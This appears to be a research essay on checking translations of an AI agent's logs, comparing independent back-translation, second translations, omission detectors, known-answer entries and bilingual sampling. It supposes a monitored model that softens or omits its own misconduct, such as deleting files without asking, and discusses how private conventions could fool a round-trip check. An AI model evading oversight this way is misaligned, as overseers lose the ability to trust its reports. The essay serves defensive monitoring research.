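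The evidence that some descriptions were right came from outside the round trip: a motive that researchers had planted, a fault in the training data, or the text that the model had been reading. Outside evidence can also improve the descriptions. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* added a second reward to the training, based on the share of names and numbers in a description that also appeared in the text. That share rose from 12.4% to 41.7%, while the variance explained barely changed, from 0.413 to 0.419. More accurate descriptions had been available all along at no cost to the round trip, but training on the round trip alone had not found them. (The new reward only looks for exact matches, so a describer could also earn it by copying names without saying anything true about them.)

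An ordinary translator's text should be more reliable than a describer's. The translator has learned from human translations, which tie each word to its meaning, whereas no such examples exist for activations. It also has room to translate everything, while a describer has to fit thousands of numbers into a few paragraphs, and a score of 0.7 means that a good part of the original is missing. So we can't use 99.3%, or even 92.4%, to estimate how much of a translated log would be false. A translator becomes more like a describer if a developer trains it to pass round trips, or if the agent writes in a private notation that has no human translations.

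No one gave these describers a reason to deceive, either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a describer might report honestly even when the monitored model would not, because training rewards it for putting as much of the activation as possible into words. The audit offers some support, since descriptions revealed a motive that the model had learned to conceal. But the describers' false claims were by-products of training that served no purpose, and the round trip failed to catch most of them. A describer with something to hide would need to change only a few claims, which would barely affect the score.

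## Checks that do not rely on the model's own return translation

A monitored model that translates in both directions can pass the round-trip check while softening the translation the overseer reads. Better evidence has to come from another AI system or from a person who knows the log's language. There are five main ways to get this evidence.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it exposes best | Main cost |
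|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent return translation | The rendering | A new back-translation | Private conventions and unexpected omissions | A second system, and someone to compare texts in the log's language |
| Second outward translation | The original | Another English version | Distortions that only one translator introduces | A second system, and the overseer's reading time |
| Direct check | The original and the rendering | A score or a list of errors | Depends on the method, but usually wrong facts more than omissions | A capable checker, and false alarms |
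| Known-answer texts | Originals that a trusted bilingual has already translated | Renderings to set beside the trusted ones | Whatever the model also does to real entries | Writing realistic texts |
| Bilingual sampling | Random entries with their renderings | A reader's list of errors | Any common distortion that the reader can recognise | Hours of skilled reading |

### A return translator from another developer

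The smallest change to the round-trip check is to have another company's model do the return translation, working from the translated text without access to the log. That model has no access to the monitored model's private conventions, such as a scale for softening words, so its return translation will probably keep the weaker wording. The extra translation is inexpensive, but someone still has to compare two texts in the log's language.

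The monitored model's return translation can be worth keeping too. Suppose it translates "The owner should be told" back with a word that means "must", while the outside model uses one that means "should". Both worked from the same English sentence, so the monitored model probably used something besides the sentence's ordinary meaning, such as a convention, a guess from context or the log itself. A program could count the entries in which only the monitored model's version matches the original. Even an honest model would produce some, since models tend to be best at translating their own output back. But if there were far more than a trusted translator produces, the overseer would have good reason to pay a bilingual reader to check them.

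An outside translator can still repair softened text, as Oksanen's tuned translator did. Using a translator from a different developer helps with private conventions, but it doesn't remove the expectations many models share about how a maintenance log usually reads.

Two studies of AI mistakes suggest that such expectations could overlap a lot, though neither deals with translation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models get a multiple-choice question wrong, they agree on the wrong answer more often if they come from the same developer or share a base architecture. This is a reason to use an outside translator. However, more accurate models also agree more often on their wrong answers, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend as models become more capable. An overseer who picks the strongest outside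 model may therefore get one whose guesses resemble the monitored model's.

### A second translation of the original

The outside system can instead translate the original log into English. It never sees the untrusted model's translation, so it can't repair any softened wording there. The overseer can then compare the two English versions directly. The difference between "I tidied the old files" and "I deleted the old files without asking" would be easy to notice.

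Reading two translations together can draw attention to errors. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), graders of Chinese-to-English translations marked more major accuracy errors when they saw two versions side by side than when they saw each alone. The study suggests this helps especially when only one version contains the error. However, the graders also had the Chinese original, so they could tell which version was wrong.

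Different models don't often make major errors on the same passage. In Metzger and colleagues' comparison of four companies' models on Buddhist scripture, 150 passages had at least one translation with a major error. The judges found a major error by only one model in 132 of those passages, by two in 17, by three in one, and by all four in none. These counts probably understate the overlap, because the judges examined only translations that were far from the published human versions, so they did not check 322 of the 600 translations of those passages. Still, an overseer with a second translation would often have had a better version to compare with the bad one.

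This method also turns up many harmless differences. Among translations moderately far from the human versions, the judges considered about 80% valid alternatives. An overseer who investigated every difference would spend much of their time on style.

A second translation also can't reveal what both translators left out. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) warns that a judge who compares a translation with a trusted version, but doesn't see the source, can do well on average and still fail on omissions, additions and negation. An overseer comparing two untrusted versions is in an even weaker position.

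#### Habits that translators share

If the monitored model softens its log to protect itself, another company's model has no obvious reason to do the same. Softening that is a habit from training is more likely to appear in both models' versions. When Ferrara and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase slurs, it toned them down without being asked, and a different model with similar training might do so too.

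Some evidence suggests that machine translators share a tendency to flatten the emotion in a text. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) scores translations by how strongly their words are associated with eight basic emotions. Several machine translators scored lower than a human translator, and human editors' corrections generally brought their scores closer to the human translator's.

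Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026), in *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, tested three generations of language models on famous lines from five Soviet comedies. In one film, a kindergarten director playing a wolf introduces himself with a menacing rhyme. Models given no hint that the line was special almost always translated the meaning accurately but dropped the rhyme, and with it the joke. Someone comparing two such translations would not see that anything was missing. If translations of a server log lost a note of alarm in the same way, it might matter a great deal.

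A high correlation between translators would make a second opinion much less valuable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical for people. Suppose that two translators each soften 10% of a log's entries. If they do so independently, both will soften the same entry 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.77, the figure rises to about 8%:

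0.1² + 0.77 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.08.

Results from forecasting may not carry over to translation, and the results for Buddhist scripture suggest that translators' mistakes overlap less, at least when the mistakes are large. None of these studies measured how often two translators soften the same obligation.

Even so, two translations are safer than one. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested three commercial models on the Greek of the ancient physician Galen, and advises non-experts not to treat a single AI translation as evidence. It also suggests having models write uncertain technical terms in English letters and add their best guess in brackets, as expert translators do. A second translator could do the same with a log's unclear abbreviations, so the overseer could see where it was guessing.

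### Finding omissions by deleting phrases

Quality estimation is a direct check that predicts how good a translation is without a trusted version to compare it with. Critical-error detection is narrower and checks only whether the translation contains a serious change of meaning. Either can be more useful if it shows where the problem is. GemSpanEval, a Google system that Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) describe in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, marks each suspected error and gives its type and severity. It also quotes the surrounding words, so that if a word such as "should" appears more than once, a reader can tell which one is marked.

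*As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2022) presents a way to find omissions with an ordinary translation model. The method, contrastive conditioning, uses the model to score an existing translation instead of writing a new one.

1. A grammar program identifies phrases in the original that the translator might have left out.
2. The translation model calculates how probable the rendering is as a translation of the full original.
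3. The program deletes one phrase from the original, and the model scores the same rendering again.
4. If the score goes up, the program flags the phrase as a probable omission.
5. The program restores the phrase and repeats the test with the next one.

For an original *X* and a rendering *Y* made up of the words or pieces of words *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the score is

score(*Y* | *X*) = (1/|*Y*|) × Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *X*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁),

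where |*Y*| is the number of pieces. It is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each piece.

Suppose the original means "I deleted the old files without asking" and the rendering is "I deleted the old files." After "files", a model that has read the full original expects "without", so it might give the full stop a probability of only 0.05. If the other five words each have a probability of 0.8, the score is

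(5 × ln 0.8 + ln 0.05) / 6 ≈ −0.69.

Deleting "without asking" from the original makes the full stop more probable. If its probability rises to 0.8, the score rises to −0.22 and the program flags the phrase. Deleting "old" lowers the score, because the rendering then contains a word with no source. If the probability of "old" falls to 0.01, the score drops to about −1.42, and the program correctly does not flag "old".

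The program finds additions by reversing the process, deleting phrases from the translation and scoring the original. The scoring model can be any translation model for the two languages, so an overseer doesn't need one from the monitored model's developer. Scoring takes a fraction of the time that translating does.

The method is much less suited to detecting softening. It tests only phrases that contain a noun, main verb, adjective, number, adverb or interjection. English "must" is an auxiliary verb, so the program would not delete it on its own to check whether the obligation had survived.

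The method had modest results on real translations. Bilingual raters agreed that 39% of the flagged source phrases were badly translated in English to German and 20% in Chinese to English. The method caught 19% of sentences with a known omission in English to German and 62% in Chinese to English. Its flags for additions were correct only about 2% of the time in English to German and 1% in Chinese to English.

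*With a Little Help from the Authors* (Plátek, Lango and Dušek, 2023) reports a lower figure from a repeat of the human evaluation. Two new raters saw the same English-to-German examples and agreed with only 22% of the flags for omission. Much of the difference came from trivial or easily inferred information, whose omission the first raters counted as an error in 107 cases and the new raters in only 7. The two pairs were closer on important omissions, with 114 and 80 cases out of about 610. An overseer would therefore have to decide beforehand whether a missing detail counts as an error even when a reader could infer it.

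### Newer checks that read both texts

In *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints*, Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026) look for words with no counterpart. They compute an embedding for every word in both texts and score each source word as 1 minus its highest similarity to any word in the translation. A high score suggests an omission.

Long documents make this harder, because "files" may have a close match elsewhere in a log even if its own sentence is missing. Wastl and colleagues therefore first match large blocks of the two texts, then search within smaller and smaller blocks. For English to German, an omitted word scored higher than one that was kept about 87% of the time, up from 83% without the narrowing. For Japanese to Chinese, the figure rose from 73% to 79%. These are good results for a method that needs no special training. However, "must" and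 "should" have similar embeddings, so the method would probably find a match for "must" even if the translation had softened it to "should".

An AI judge can handle meaning more flexibly, but it may do much better on artificial errors than on natural ones. In *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) asked models whether English-to-German translations contained a critical error. GPT-4o's Matthews correlation (where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance) was 0.95 on a set built from planted errors but only 0.33 on an older set with subtler changes of meaning. After further training, the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.94 and 0.51. Current models are considerably stronger, but the gap is still a reason to be careful with a checker that has been shown to work only on planted errors. Training increased the share of planted errors that Oksanen's checker found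 from 22% to 90%, but on real Finnish text it mostly raised false alarms.

AI judges are particularly weak at detecting omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had each judge read the transcript of a medical consultation and a note meant to record it. The benchmark paired each flawed note with a correct version. Across eight judge designs, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not make the judges usable.

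Fox and colleagues suggest that a judge asked "is anything missing?" has nothing to examine, because an omission leaves no text. They got better results by having a model list the facts in a transcript and then look for each one in the corresponding note. For a log entry, the list might include "the agent deleted the old files" and "the agent did not ask first". The judge would have to find the second fact in the translation or report that it was absent.

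One version, which checked every fact separately, caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of correct notes. Another, which did everything in a single request at roughly a tenth of the cost, caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both missed omissions when the note repeated the same fact elsewhere. A translation should be easier to check because it is supposed to keep everything, while a medical note can reasonably leave things out. But even the better version missed most of the omissions, so an overseer should not assume that a capable judge will notice one.

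The strongest direct checks still did better than back-translation on Buddhist scripture. The 10% of passages that Metzger's strong judges rated riskiest contained 81.6% of the major errors, compared with 46.4% for back-translation, though those judges had also decided which errors were major.

*AskQE*, however, provides some evidence that back-translation helps. One variant of its question method skipped the back-translation and answered the questions directly from the foreign text. This variant was worse at separating minor errors from critical ones in every language pair. Part of the difference may be due to the similarity measure, which was changed because the variant compared answers in two languages. Direct checks are probably better with a strong bilingual judge, but a weaker judge may do better comparing two texts in one language.

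### Texts whose correct translation is already known

The overseer can also mix in entries that a trusted bilingual has already translated. The monitored model translates these along with the real log, and the overseer compares its English with the trusted English. This requires no return translation, and because the bilingual has done the work in advance, the overseer doesn't need a reader of the log's language during the check. The model can't use a private convention to pass, since the comparison depends only on what the English says.

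Newly written test entries are safer than published texts, whose translations the model may have memorized. The entries should describe the kind of conduct that worries the overseer, with the abbreviations and half-finished sentences of a real log. The model may also be able to identify a test entry from its memory of the job, for example if the entry describes deleting files that the model never deleted. Using a fresh copy with no memory of the job would help, provided that a fresh copy also translates the real entries.

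The trusted translation can also be wrong. Fox and colleagues audited 98 reference notes from two public collections of medical consultations and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. A short log entry leaves far less room for error, but a second bilingual person should still check the trusted translation before the overseer treats a discrepancy as evidence against the model. A sentence can also have many correct translations, so the overseer should compare their content rather than their exact wording.

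As with the overseer's own test sentences, good results mean little if the model can recognise the test. Bad results are more informative, because if the model repeatedly translates words for deletion as "tidying" in the known texts, the overseer has no reason to trust the word "tidying" in its translations of the real texts.

### Reading a random sample

A trusted bilingual reader can compare a random sample of the real entries with their translations. The model should deliver the whole translation before anyone chooses the sample, so that it cannot translate only the chosen entries well. Because the sample is random, the overseer doesn't have to guess which subjects the model might misreport.

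Suppose that a share *p* of passages contains a distortion and the bilingual always recognises one. The chance that a random passage is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* passages in the sample are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one distortion, this must be no more than 0.05:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

If 1% of passages contain a distortion, the formula gives 298.1, so the bilingual reader has to read 299 passages. If 0.1% do, the number is 2,995. The number is approximately 3 divided by *p*.

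The formula assumes a very large body of text. In a log of 500 entries with five distortions, each clean entry the bilingual reads slightly raises the chance that the next one is distorted. A sample of 225 entries is therefore enough for the same 95% chance of finding at least one distortion, but that is still 45% of the log.

Popov and colleagues' professional translators typically needed 6.3 minutes per passage. At that rate, carefully reading 299 passages would take about 31 hours, and reading 2,995 would take about 315. Those translators also graded grammar and style, so a reader looking only for changes of meaning could presumably go faster.

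Faster readers find far fewer errors. In the translation competition that supplied the texts, graders spent a median of 34 seconds per passage and marked an average of 0.65 errors. The professional translators marked 4.66, and bilinguals without that professional background, who took about two and a half minutes, marked 3.34.

If a hurried reader notices one distortion in seven, the effective rate falls from 1% to about 0.14%, and the sample has to grow to about 2,100 passages. At 34 seconds each, these would take about 20 hours to read, compared with 31 hours for the careful reading. This calculation works only if the reader misses distortions at random. If the reader always skims past the word "should", a larger sample won't help them find distortions that involve it.

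Bilingual readers do seem to miss small changes. In *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting*, Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat (2023) asked 40 people who knew Portuguese and English to look for serious translation errors. Some translations had one or two altered words that reversed the meaning, such as "harms" for "benefits". Participants usually missed these errors without help, but found significantly more when a program highlighted phrases that might differ in meaning. Some complained about false positives, and there was also a concern that highlights might make people less alert to errors elsewhere. An overseer could have the bilingual reader check each passage first without highlights and then with them.

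When misconduct is rare, known-answer texts can detect distortion with far fewer entries than random sampling. Suppose that 2% of entries record misconduct and the model softens half of those, so that 1% of the log is distorted. A random sample needs 299 entries for a 95% chance of including a softened one. If the overseer instead writes five known-answer entries about misconduct, and the model treats them like real ones, the chance that it softens at least one is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. Random sampling is still valuable because it doesn't require the overseer to write test entries that the model treats as real or to guess which subjects it distorts.

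### How consistency makes a distortion easier to trace

If the return translator can't see the original, a distortion generally has to follow a pattern that the translator can reverse, or the back-translation check will catch it. Once a bilingual reader has found one case, that pattern can help an overseer find the others.

Suppose that 100 of a log's 500 entries contain a word meaning "must", and the model weakens all of them to "should". A bilingual reader who checks 14 random entries has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one of the 100. The overseer can then have a program search the original for that word, which would find the other 99 entries even though the overseer can't read them.

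A model that softens only five entries is harder to catch, but its return translator needs a clue to which uses of "should" stand for "must", perhaps the subject of the entry or a slightly unusual phrase. If the bilingual finds one of the five and works out the clue, that clue may lead to the other four. The model could instead soften each entry in a different, improvised way, leaving no pattern to find, but an independent return translator would then be more likely to expose each one.

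The trade-off disappears when the return translator can guess routine content or read the original, since it then needs no pattern.

### Weak checkers and missing readers

All of these checks need a person or system that understands the original, at least while the overseer is preparing the check. A checker weaker than the monitored model may follow the facts but miss the tone. Metzger's weaker judges were also less reliable at identifying major errors.

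Zamaraeva and colleagues found a similar limit. Automatic quality scores did not track human judgements of the comedy lines, even when calculated on those lines alone. Neither did an AI judge that read the whole film. A judge did track them when it assessed each line separately, with an approved translation and a short explanation of what mattered. An overseer could write comparable guidance about permission, blame and obligation, but somebody would first have to identify the entries where these matter.

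These checks are harder for rare languages. There may be no reasonably good independent translator, and the few people who read the language may be expensive or connected to the work under review. The outside system and the monitored model are also likely to have trouble with the same unusual terms, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that the translation is correct.

A private notation may have no outside reader, which is also the difficulty with a model's activations. Another company's model cannot translate English into a notation it has never seen, and no bilingual person can prepare known answers or read a sample. The overseer could ask the monitored model for a dictionary, but the model could distort that too. The remaining options are to compare the English translation with facts outside the log, such as whether the old files are still on the disk, or to require the agent to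 keep its records in a language that other people can read.
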